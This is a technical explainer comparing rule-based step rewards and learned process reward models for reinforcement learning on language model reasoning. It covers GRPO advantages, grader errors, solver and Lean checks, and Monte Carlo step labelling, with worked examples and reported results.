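# Rule-based step rewards and learned process reward models: precision, interpretability and unconventional reasoning

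## What is a step reward, and what must it get right?

A step reward is a score for one intermediate step of a language model's written reasoning. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring solutions more likely. A grader can score only the final answer or every step. Scoring every step gives the model more to learn from, provided the grader can distinguish right steps from wrong ones. Judging steps is harder than checking an answer, because a problem with one right answer can usually be solved correctly in many ways.

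The policy is the model being trained. In the basic loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to make small changes to the policy's weights. In mathematics and programming, a simple check of the answer can often replace the reward model. This variant is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, defines as learning from reward signals that come from checkable outcomes, executed code, formal proofs and other reliable forms of verification.

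### How scores change the model

A widely used method for turning scores into changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and the grader gives each solution $i$ a reward $r_i$. The program then computes an advantage for each solution:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

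A positive advantage makes that solution's tokens (word fragments) more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If four solutions have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. The population formula for the standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four, also gives 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Some implementations, including a worked example in Hugging Face's course documentation, divide by three instead, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87. The choice of formula changes the size of each advantage but not its sign.

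If all four solutions earn 1, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four earn 0. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that a small constant keeps the program from dividing by zero. The share of all-right groups grows as the policy improves, so *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong solutions. Adding this filter, the last of several changes, raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 42 to 50. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports discarding 60.7% of the groups in one run that used the same filter.

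GRPO therefore depends on differences in score within a group. If a grader gives two solutions the same score, training cannot favour one over the other.

### Outcome rewards and step rewards

Consider a small problem. Someone has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. How many are left?

- Solution A: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 9 = 27.
- Solution B: 12 − 9 = 3 left in one box, then 12 + 12 + 3 = 27.
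- Solution C: 3 × 9 = 27.

Solution A uses the standard method. Solution B is correct but unusual, taking all nine pencils out of one box and counting what remains. Solution C multiplies the number of boxes by the number of pencils given away, which makes no sense, and gets 27 by luck.

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it gives all three solutions a 1. If these three were the whole group, the policy would learn nothing. If the group also included a fourth solution with the wrong answer, 28, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1, 0, and each of the first three solutions would have an advantage of +0.58. Training would then reinforce the nonsense in C as much as the reasoning in A.

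The opposite error happens too. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in long tasks a run can fail despite many correct intermediate steps, and an outcome reward then penalizes them all. Developers accept this because outcome rewards take few resources to produce and are reliable, the two advantages that the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) lists first.

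A step reward, or process reward, scores each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses step rewards. It pools the step scores of the whole group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of these normalized scores from its own step to the end of the solution. In the pencil example, a perfect grader would give 1 to each of the two steps in A and B, and 0 to the single step in C. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the normalized score is +0.5 for each right step and −2 for the wrong one. The first steps of A and B get an advantage of +1, their second steps get +0.5, and C gets −2. Training now separates C from the other two, which the outcome reward could not do. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments with a small model, the step version of GRPO also did better than the outcome version on two mathematics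 benchmarks.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

Perfect graders are rare, so we can apply two crude ones to the same five steps. The first is a reference matcher, which accepts a step only if it appears in a reference solution, here Solution A. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) used a related method, comparing the policy's steps with the worked solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The second is an arithmetic checker, which accepts any line whose calculation is correct.

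| Step | Right? | Reference matcher | Arithmetic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: 3 × 12 = 36 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| A2: 36 − 9 = 27 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| B1: 12 − 9 = 3 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| B2: 12 + 12 + 3 = 27 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| C1: 3 × 9 = 27 | no | rejects | accepts |

A false reject is a correct step that the grader scores as wrong, and a false accept is a wrong step that it scores as correct. The matcher makes two false rejects, both in Solution B. The arithmetic checker makes one false accept, in Solution C, where the step correctly computes 3 × 9 = 27 but should not multiply those two numbers.

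Precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct, and coverage (also called recall) is the share of correct steps that the grader accepts. The matcher has a precision of 2/2 and a coverage of 2/4. The checker has a precision of 4/5 and a coverage of 4/4.

The checker's numbers make it look better than it is. It gives all five steps the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The matcher does produce a signal, but despite its perfect precision, part of that signal favors the wrong solution. Its step scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 give the first line of B, the correct solution, an advantage of −1.63, and the only line of C, the lucky one, an advantage of −0.82. B does worse because the advantages of its two rejected lines are added together.

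*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general account of how such errors affect GRPO when every reward is 0 or 1. The expected gap in advantage between good and bad solutions is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and

$$J = 1 - \text{false-accept rate} - \text{false-reject rate}.$$

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of right ones that it rejects. When $J$ is positive, training moves the policy in the right direction, with a strength that depends on $J$. When $J$ is zero there is no signal, and when it is negative the policy learns the wrong thing. The same calculation over the five pencil steps gives the checker $J = 0$ and the matcher $J = 0.5$, so the matcher is a usable grader by this measure. But $J$ is an average over all the right steps, and the matcher's false rejects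 all fall on one route. A policy trained with the matcher could therefore improve on average while completely unlearning that route.

Published results don't always use "precision" as defined above. Benchmarks for step graders often treat errors as the thing to find, so precision means the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. By that measure, the matcher's precision is 33% rather than 100%, because only one of the three steps it flags is wrong. *MPBench* (2025) reports a weighted mix of both views. The meaning of "F1", normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also varies. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether models can find the first error in a solution, uses it for the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that do not. Another benchmark, PRMBench, averages two separate F1 scores, according to *Process Reward Models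 Meet Planning* (2026).

### Why researchers began to score steps

Solutions like C occur in practice. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language, GSM8K. Human annotators marked wrong steps in the models' solutions. The DeepMind team used these marks to compute a trace error rate, the share of correctly answered problems where the reasoning contained at least one wrong step. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly multiplied three by two, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still reached the right total for two days.

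The paper's headline result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the two figures come from very different systems. The 14.0% is for PaLM-540B, an earlier and much larger model that had only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% is for a 70-billion-parameter model that was first trained to imitate human-written solutions and then trained against a reward model, which had learned from final answers with no human step labels. The versions that used step labels had similar trace error, at 3.5% and 3.8%. Oddly, the reward model that had learned from final answers agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

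A comparison within the paper is better evidence for step supervision. One model trained on final answers alone and another imitated full human solutions, with no reward model in either case. Their final-answer error rates were almost the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace error rates are uncertain, since each rests on 200 problems and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator sufficed. Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used far more step labels, found that step supervision also did better on final answers.

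Grade-school problems probably understate how often solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps. In *ProcessBench*, whose solutions came from models of 2024 and earlier, 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems from GSM8K contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested how outcome-only training affects reasoning that is reasonably sound at the start. They chose chess because a strong engine can check nearly everything a model writes about a position. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to analyse candidate moves in a fixed template, with an estimated winning chance for each move. Then they applied GRPO with a reward for the chosen move only, which came from a small neural network that estimated the chance of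 winning after the move. The share of best moves rose from about 21% to about 54%, but the error in the models' stated winning chances grew by 46% in one model and 112% in the other. The second model recommended the move its own analysis rated highest in only 31% of positions.

Kim and colleagues then added step rewards. A program picked each claim out of the template, compared it with the engine's analysis and scored it between 0 and 1. Training gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often. Move accuracy stayed about the same, the error in winning chances dropped below its starting level, and agreement between analysis and move rose to about 98%.

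They repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model:

| Training | Right final answers | Right arithmetic claims | Answer agrees with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome and step rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The paper says that outcome-only training reduced reasoning quality in both experiments, which is accurate for chess. In the mathematics experiment, the arithmetic improved slightly, but the model increasingly gave answers that its own written reasoning did not support.

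The gains from step rewards are partly circular, because the training rewarded much the same properties that the tables measure. Three language models provided a partly independent check by grading the chess commentary. At equal move accuracy, they gave the step-trained models average scores of 3.4 and 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 for models trained on outcomes alone. However, the outcome-trained models had never learned the template, which may explain some of the difference.

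There is more evidence of harm from outcome-only training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that reason about images. Outcome-only training raised the share of correct answers but did not change the share that were both correct and consistently reasoned. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that an outcome-trained model scored much lower on contest problems when its reasoning also had to be correct.

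Kim and colleagues scored steps with a program, Uesato and colleagues trained a model on human marks, and most step graders derive from one of these two approaches. A rule-based step reward comes from a fixed program, such as a string match, a solver or a proof checker, that applies the same written test to every step. A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step based on what it learned from labelled examples.

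## How do rule-based step rewards check a step?

To score a step by rule, a program extracts a checkable piece from the policy's output, such as an equation, a game move or a logical formula. It then applies a fixed test to that piece and turns the result into a number. The tests differ a lot in what a pass proves, and the table lists the main kinds from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Kind of rule | What the program reads | What a pass proves |
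|---|---|---|
| Key-step match | The text of the solution | An expected result appears somewhere in it |
| Arithmetic check | The equations in the text | The equations are true |
| Oracle action set | The chosen action | A solving program would choose this action or rates it equally good |
| Logic solver | Formulas that the policy writes | The conclusion follows from the formulas it cites |
| Proof assistant | A proof in a formal language | The command is sound at that point, and a finished proof establishes the theorem |

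### Matching expected results

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-VL*, used two rule-based rewards, StepRAR and StepRVR, to train models to answer questions about images. StepRAR, the "accuracy" rule, checks the policy's solution for key steps, which are intermediate results taken from a reference solution. GPT-4 extracted these steps from reference solutions in Mulberry-260k, a dataset of reasoning paths that several models found by searching together. The matching is mechanical, but it relies on language models for both the reference reasoning and the choice of key steps.

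The team trimmed each key step to a few core words and added equivalent forms, so that a typeset fraction, "6/3 = 2" and "6 divided by 3 equals 2" all count as the same step. The match score $k$ is the number of key steps found divided by the number expected. The reward is then

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha k & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ \alpha k & \text{if the final answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if there is no final answer} \end{cases}$$

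with $\alpha = 0.1$. A wrong solution that contains three of six key steps earns 0.05.

StepRVR, the "validity" rule, checks the layout:

$$r_{\text{val}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the solution is complete and in order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A solution is complete if it has a background analysis (a description of the image and a rationale), step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. It is in order if the background comes before the steps and the answer comes after them. The paper calls this second condition "reasoning logic", but it doesn't test whether one line follows logically from another.

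Both rules score whole solutions, despite their names. The program computes $k$ over the full text, adds the two rewards together and calculates one advantage for the entire solution. Training can therefore favour a solution with more key steps, but it can't give extra credit to the lines that contain them.

On the pencil problem, suppose the only key step is "36", the total number of pencils. Solution A contains it, but Solution B (correct but unusual) and Solution C (right by luck) do not. If all three have the required layout, their rewards are 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so this small gap gives A an advantage of +1.41 and B and C −0.71 each. Any positive $\alpha$ would give the same result. If the group also includes a fourth solution with a wrong answer and no key step, A gets +0.72, B and C get +0.50 each, and the wrong solution gets −1.72. A small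 $\alpha$ therefore protects the correct but unusual solution from a negative advantage only when the group also contains wrong answers, and such groups become rarer as the policy improves.

Across eight benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 53.3 to 57.1 with the two rules and fell to 51.4 with ordinary outcome-only GRPO. That comparison favors the rules, because the R1-VL model was first trained to imitate the reference solutions, while the team applied GRPO directly to the original model. In a fairer test on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, every version received the same preparation. The prepared model scored 61.7, compared with 62.3 after adding outcome rewards and 63.5 after adding the two rules. Another table in the paper lists the prepared model's score as 61.2, so the 1.2-point gain over outcome rewards is not much larger than the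 discrepancy between the paper's baselines.

### Recomputing the arithmetic

An arithmetic checker needs no reference solution. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, used one to filter training data rather than to compute a reward. In each round a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and then trained on those that passed four tests:

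- The final answer is right.
- At least 80% of the equations that the program finds are correct. The program recomputes each one with SymPy, an algebra library.
- No named quantity changes by more than half between mentions that are more than two steps apart.
- Counts of people or objects are whole numbers and not negative, and parts add up to the whole where the program can detect them.

After five rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K test problems had risen from 80.5% to 91.0%. Filtering by final answer alone reached 85.8%.

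The filter removed about 34% of the solutions with right answers. Zhang describes these as lucky guesses with flawed reasoning, which is probably too strong. Only 15.9% of the right-answer solutions failed the arithmetic test, so more than half of the removed solutions passed it and failed one of the other two tests. The test on named quantities matches strings, so a sound solution can fail it by using the word "total" for two different totals. The filter is also lenient in places, since a solution with one wrong equation out of five still meets the 80% threshold.

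Solution C would most likely pass all four tests. Its answer is right, 3 × 9 = 27 is true, and 27 is a plausible number of pencils. As the table of pencil steps showed, an arithmetic check alone can't separate C from A and B. A rule checks a property exactly, but a step with that property may still be bad reasoning. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) states that its own checks on agents' intermediate results have the same limit, since they verify stated properties and not every reasoning step. To catch C, a program would need some representation of the problem itself, for example that 12 is a number of pencils per box while 9 is a number of pencils.

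The same idea extends to algebra with a somewhat weaker guarantee. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) interrupts a model when it writes a false equation. To test an equation, it substitutes sampled values for the variables and compares the two sides. A pass is not a proof, because the two sides may agree at the sampled values and differ elsewhere. For instance, the false identity $x^2 = x$ holds at 0 and 1.

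### Comparing actions with a solver's choice

In some tasks a conventional program can work out the best next move from any position. Researchers call such a program an oracle. Yuan and colleagues used oracles to score a language model as it played three puzzle games. At each position the oracle produces a set of preferred actions, including all those it considers equally good, and the policy's action earns

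$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the action is in the oracle's set} \\ 0 & \text{if it is legal but outside the set} \\ -1 & \text{if it is illegal or unreadable} \end{cases}$$

Each game needs its own oracle:

- **Sokoban**, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The oracle searches for the shortest solutions, and its set contains every move that reduces the remaining distance by one.
- **Sudoku.** The oracle has the unique solution. It prefers cells that have only one possible digit, and otherwise the cells with the fewest possibilities. A correct digit in any other cell earns 0, and a wrong digit earns −1.
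- **Minesweeper.** The oracle can't see the mines. It lists every layout that fits the visible clues and counts how often each cell holds a mine. If the clues allow four layouts and a cell has a mine in one of them, its risk is 25%. The oracle prefers cells that are certainly safe to open or certainly mined and so right to flag. If there are none, it prefers the cell with the lowest risk.

What a score of +1 guarantees depends on the game. In Sokoban, it proves that the move lies on a shortest solution. In Minesweeper, it may only mean that the move was the least risky guess, and the oracle wins just 78.6% of games. In all three games, the program checks only the final action and not the written reasoning, so a model that picks a good move for a bad reason still gets +1.

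Training can also turn a score of 0 into a penalty. The policy proposes four actions at each position, and the program subtracts their average reward from each action's reward. If three proposals earn 1 and the fourth earns 0, the fourth gets −0.75. Training can therefore discourage a correct Sudoku entry just because the oracle would have filled in a different cell first.

Yuan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each game. The table gives the share of games won, averaged over five sets of 100:

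| Player | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Oracle step rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The oracle itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

These gains are large, with two qualifications. First, both methods generated 256 responses for the first move of each training update, but the team did not match total computation over whole games. Second, besides scoring actions, the oracle steered training games toward promising positions, because the program carried out one of the highest-scoring actions after each set of four proposals. In Sokoban, a simpler version without this procedure won 22.6% of games, so most of the improvement over GRPO remained.

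Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. With the three games added to ordinary mathematics training, oracle rewards gave an average of 52.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 51.3% for outcome rewards.

The team then tried the method on customer-service tasks, which have no exact oracle, so a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, supplied reference actions. A program compared tool calls with the reference almost character by character, while a looser matcher compared messages by meaning. On held-out airline tasks, the success rate was 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for outcome-only GRPO. The +1/0/−1 scheme is still a rule, but the judgement of what to do comes from a learned model, much as it did with GPT-4's key steps.

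### Checking each inference with a logic solver

In logic puzzles, a program can check the reasoning itself, usually with an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these can't all be true at once, the conclusion follows.

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this test for step rewards in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*. Their policy writes each step both in ordinary language and as a formula, and the solver then classifies the formula. We illustrate the categories with a puzzle of our own. Ann, Ben and Cy live in houses 1 to 3, one per house. Cy lives in house 1, and Ann's house has a lower number than Ben's.

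- "Ann lives in house 2" is valid, because it follows from the clues, and novel, because no earlier step implies it.
- "Ann does not live in house 3", if it comes next, is valid but no longer novel.
- "Ann and Ben live in different houses" is a tautology here, since it follows from the one-per-house rule without any clue.
- "Ben lives in house 2" contradicts the clues.

The reward favours novel steps and penalizes contradictions. Without the novelty test, a policy could collect rewards by restating what it had already shown. A novel step can still be useless, however, if the fact it adds has no bearing on the question.

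The policy also translates the clues into formulas, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose it reverses the second clue and writes that Ben's house has the lower number. The translated clues would still pass the program's check that they are consistent and have exactly one solution (Cy in 1, Ben in 2, Ann in 3). The solver would then approve "Ann lives in house 3", which is a valid deduction from the mistranslated clues. Only a check of the final answer would reveal the mistake. Even so, training with this method beat the best outcome-only training on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles of this kind, by up to 15.4 points across the models tested.

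Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, avoided this problem by using datasets that state the premises both in ordinary language and as formulas. Their system, PROOF-R1, lets the policy think freely and then requires a list of formal steps. Each step names the earlier lines it depends on, its conclusion and the rule of inference it uses. The program scores it as follows:

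| Result of the checks | Score |
|---|---|
| The step does not have the required format | 0 |
| The format is right, but the conclusion does not follow from the cited lines | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step does not correctly apply the rule it names, or it adds nothing new | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1.0 |

In one of the paper's examples, a model infers that Alex has no access to a system because Alex is not a manager. The solver rejects this inference because the premises don't rule out that Alex has access for another reason, and in fact Alex has access as an engineer. A rejected conclusion can't support later steps, because the program accepts citations only to the premises and to conclusions that have already passed.

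Some rules of inference are harder to apply than others, so the program subtracts a running average for the relevant rule from each step's score. It keeps that average between 0.3 and 0.7, so a fully correct step always gets a positive training signal from the verifier, and a step whose conclusion does not follow always gets a negative one. The program also traces the final answer back through the cited lines and gives credit for the answer only to the steps it depends on.

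PROOF-R1 mostly improved how carefully the models reasoned. On ProverQA, a benchmark of logic problems, the share of steps whose conclusions followed from the lines they cited rose from 67.6% to 70.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The share that also correctly applied the rule they named rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. Training rewarded these properties, so the increases are partly circular, but answers improved as well. On the hardest problems, this model averaged 44.9% correct answers with the full method and 37.9% with the same method without step verification.

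The solver's verdicts themselves look dependable. The team rechecked more than 30,000 formal steps with three other verification programs and found no contradictory verdicts. GPT-5.5, which saw the formulas but not the verdicts, agreed with the solver in 99.7% of sampled cases after weighting.

All of these checks apply to formulas. The paper proves that a verified chain of steps establishes its answer, but the proof assumes that the formulas faithfully represent the original statements and that the premises are consistent. If the premises contradict each other, they imply everything, so the solver would approve any conclusion. The checks do not cover the free-form thinking that comes before the formal steps. *VeriLogic* (2026), which rewards formal proofs in a similar way, states that its checks do not independently verify every step in ordinary language.

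### Grading a proof command by command

When the policy writes the whole proof in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, there is no gap between the reasoning and its formal version. A Lean proof is a series of commands, called tactics, each of which transforms the statement still to be proved. Lean checks every tactic and reports where errors occur. A tactic that passes is a sound step, although the proof may still be far from complete. If the finished proof passes, the theorem is true as stated in Lean.

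Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into step rewards:

$$\varphi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails, for tactics before the first error} \\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails, from the first error onward} \end{cases}$$

The last line applies first-error propagation, which counts every tactic after the first error as wrong. Lean may report no error in a later tactic, but the policy generated it as the continuation of a broken proof. Removing this rule lowered the results slightly on both benchmarks.

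The training program subtracts the share of successful proofs in the group from each tactic's score, then adds the result to the outcome advantage at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic and so determines what kind of step follows. If one of four proofs succeeds, the outcome advantages are +1.73 for that proof and −0.58 for each of the others. At its first token, a tactic in the successful proof gets a further +0.75, for a total of +2.48. A sound tactic in a failed proof ends up with −0.88, and a broken one with −0.93. Lean distinguishes the two perfectly, but their totals differ by only 0.05. When Kim and Yun gave both kinds the same penalty, performance fell a little on three of four measures and rose on the fourth.

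The gains were modest. The table shows the share of theorems that STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains contest problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

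With 32 attempts, training on both tactic and outcome rewards beat outcome-only training by about 1.4 points on MiniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. A second prover improved by a point or less on each measure. Tactic rewards alone did worse than outcome rewards in the table, which makes sense because a sound tactic may not help complete the proof.

Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problem is to find all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. Their model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called a tactic that handles only linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The call failed because the problem involves an unknown function, so it received the error penalty. The substitutions received no such penalty because each was sound, even though the approach had little chance of working.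 Lean would likewise accept 3 × 9 = 27 in Solution C as a true intermediate fact in a proof that 3 × 12 − 9 = 27, even though it contributes nothing to the proof.

### What every rule needs

A rule can only check steps that a program can parse, and parsing errors are common even in simple cases. Zhang's arithmetic checker looks for two numbers joined by an operator, then an equals sign and a result. Depending on how the programmer writes that pattern, the checker could extract "12 + 3 = 27" from Solution B's correct line "12 + 12 + 3 = 27" and mark the line wrong. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) lists similar failures when SymPy compares final answers. In one case, SymPy treated −4ni and −4in as different because the symbols were in a different order and the imaginary unit was typeset differently.

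Developers also have to decide what happens when parsing fails, and they have made quite different choices:

| System | Score when the program can't read or check a step |
|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | −1, the same as an illegal move |
| Zhang, Mao and colleagues | 0, the lowest score |
| Kim and Yun | 0 if checking the proof takes more than 15 seconds |
| *Catch It Where It Happens* | No verdict, and the model continues writing |
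| Zhang | An automatic pass on arithmetic if the solution has no readable equation |

Penalizing steps that the program can't read pushes the policy toward a readable format, but it also punishes sound reasoning in any other form. Passing those steps automatically avoids this problem but lets errors through. In the first round of Zhang's experiment, about a fifth of the solutions with correct answers contained no readable equation, so the arithmetic test could not check them. In Kim and Yun's scheme, a proof too slow to check gets a slightly higher tactic score than a sound tactic in a proof that fails.

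The program also needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as right. For Sudoku and formal logic, this comes with the task. For other tasks, someone has to supply it, for example by extracting key steps from reference solutions or by turning a professional guideline into a decision tree, as researchers have done for grading medical evidence.

Finally, the task must have intermediate states that a rule can check. A rule can check a half-filled Sudoku grid against the solution, but there is no comparable test for a half-written argument about the causes of a war. Yuan and colleagues name open-ended tasks of this kind as the main unsolved problem for their method. The usual alternative is to train a model to judge the steps.

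## How is a process reward model built, and what does its score mean?

A process reward model (PRM) takes the problem and the solution so far as ordinary text input, so it needs no parser or formal version of the step and can score kinds of writing for which nobody has built a checker. Because its input includes the problem, which many rules ignore, it can learn to reject Solution C's "3 × 9 = 27", which the arithmetic checker accepted. It can also learn to treat "12 less 9 leaves 3" and "12 − 9 = 3" as the same step.

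Developers can write a standard in plain language when it would be hard to program. For example, the grading prompt in *OPV* (2025), a verifier for long solutions, includes an instruction not to mark an answer wrong just because it differs from the reference solution. Whether a particular PRM follows such a standard depends on its training, especially on what its step labels record.

### The standard design

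Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the basic PRM as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to and including step $t$, and $f_\theta$ is a language model with weights $\theta$ that outputs a single number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns that number into a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An output of 0 becomes 0.5, for example, and an output of 2 becomes 0.88.

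A language model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next token. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced that layer with a scoring head, two small layers that produce one number at the last token of each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* kept the original layer and trained the model to predict a label after each step, using the probability of the "positive" label as the score. This design lets the PRM score every step in a single pass over the solution.

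Training requires a label $y_t$ for each step, usually 1 for good and 0 for bad. The usual objective is to minimize the binary cross-entropy over the $T$ steps of a solution:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big]$$

If a step's label is 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The label can also be a fraction, as in *From Static to Dynamic* (2025). With $y_t = 0.75$, the loss is lowest at $r_t = 0.75$, so the PRM learns to predict the fraction.

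### What "correct" means

The most natural reading of $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct. Human labels roughly record correctness, but the exact criteria vary. The instructions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* required a positive step to be correct and to move the solution forward. A correct step that made no progress was neutral.

Conventions also differ on how to label the steps after a mistake. Suppose a solution says "3 × 12 = 38" and then "38 − 9 = 29". The subtraction is right but starts from a wrong number. The labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* mostly stopped at the first wrong step, which would leave the second line without a label. Under the grading prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paragraph is wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong one. Two PRMs can therefore disagree about the subtraction even though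 each is correct by its own standard.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposes one with two axioms: if every step is correct, the final answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. The second axiom is convenient for proofs, but by definition it excludes solutions that reach the right answer through an incorrect step. Solution C has the right answer, so its only step would have to count as correct.

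### Monte Carlo labels

Human step labels are expensive, and many developers estimate labels automatically instead. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularized a method that defines a good step by its potential to lead to the right answer. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times from the step in question, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. Zheng and colleagues write in their survey that Math-Shepherd validated steps with symbolic tools, but the paper's method uses only these completions and the answer check. It offers two kinds of label:

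$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of completions with } a_j = a^*}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still lists these as the two common strategies.

In the pencil problem, suppose the completer continues eight times from Solution A's first line, "3 × 12 = 36". Six completions subtract 9 and answer 27, while two add 9 and answer 45. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The step is correct, and the soft label is below 1 only because the completer sometimes makes mistakes afterwards.

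Now suppose it continues from Solution C's line, "3 × 9 = 27". That line already contains the right answer, so nearly every completion will report 27. Even a completion that corrects the mistake and starts again will probably reach 27. The soft label is therefore close to 1, and a PRM trained on these labels learns to score the nonsense step above the correct one. With hard labels, both steps get a 1.

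Math-Shepherd used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions, and trained its PRM on the hard labels because they fit a standard language-model pipeline. At least on grade-school problems, labels made from completions were more accurate than those from a rule that accepted a step if its number matched one in a reference solution. On 160 GSM8K steps that the team annotated by hand, the hard labels were right for 86% with four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer and 85% with a 13-billion-parameter completer, compared with 75% for the rule.

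More completions made the hard labels less accurate, which the team attributes to false accepts. For example, if 10% of completions from a wrong step happen to reach the right answer, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues nevertheless got their best results by accepting a step if at least one of eight completions succeeded, and results worsened as they raised the threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more wrong steps, but it also rejects correct steps in problems that the completer usually fails.

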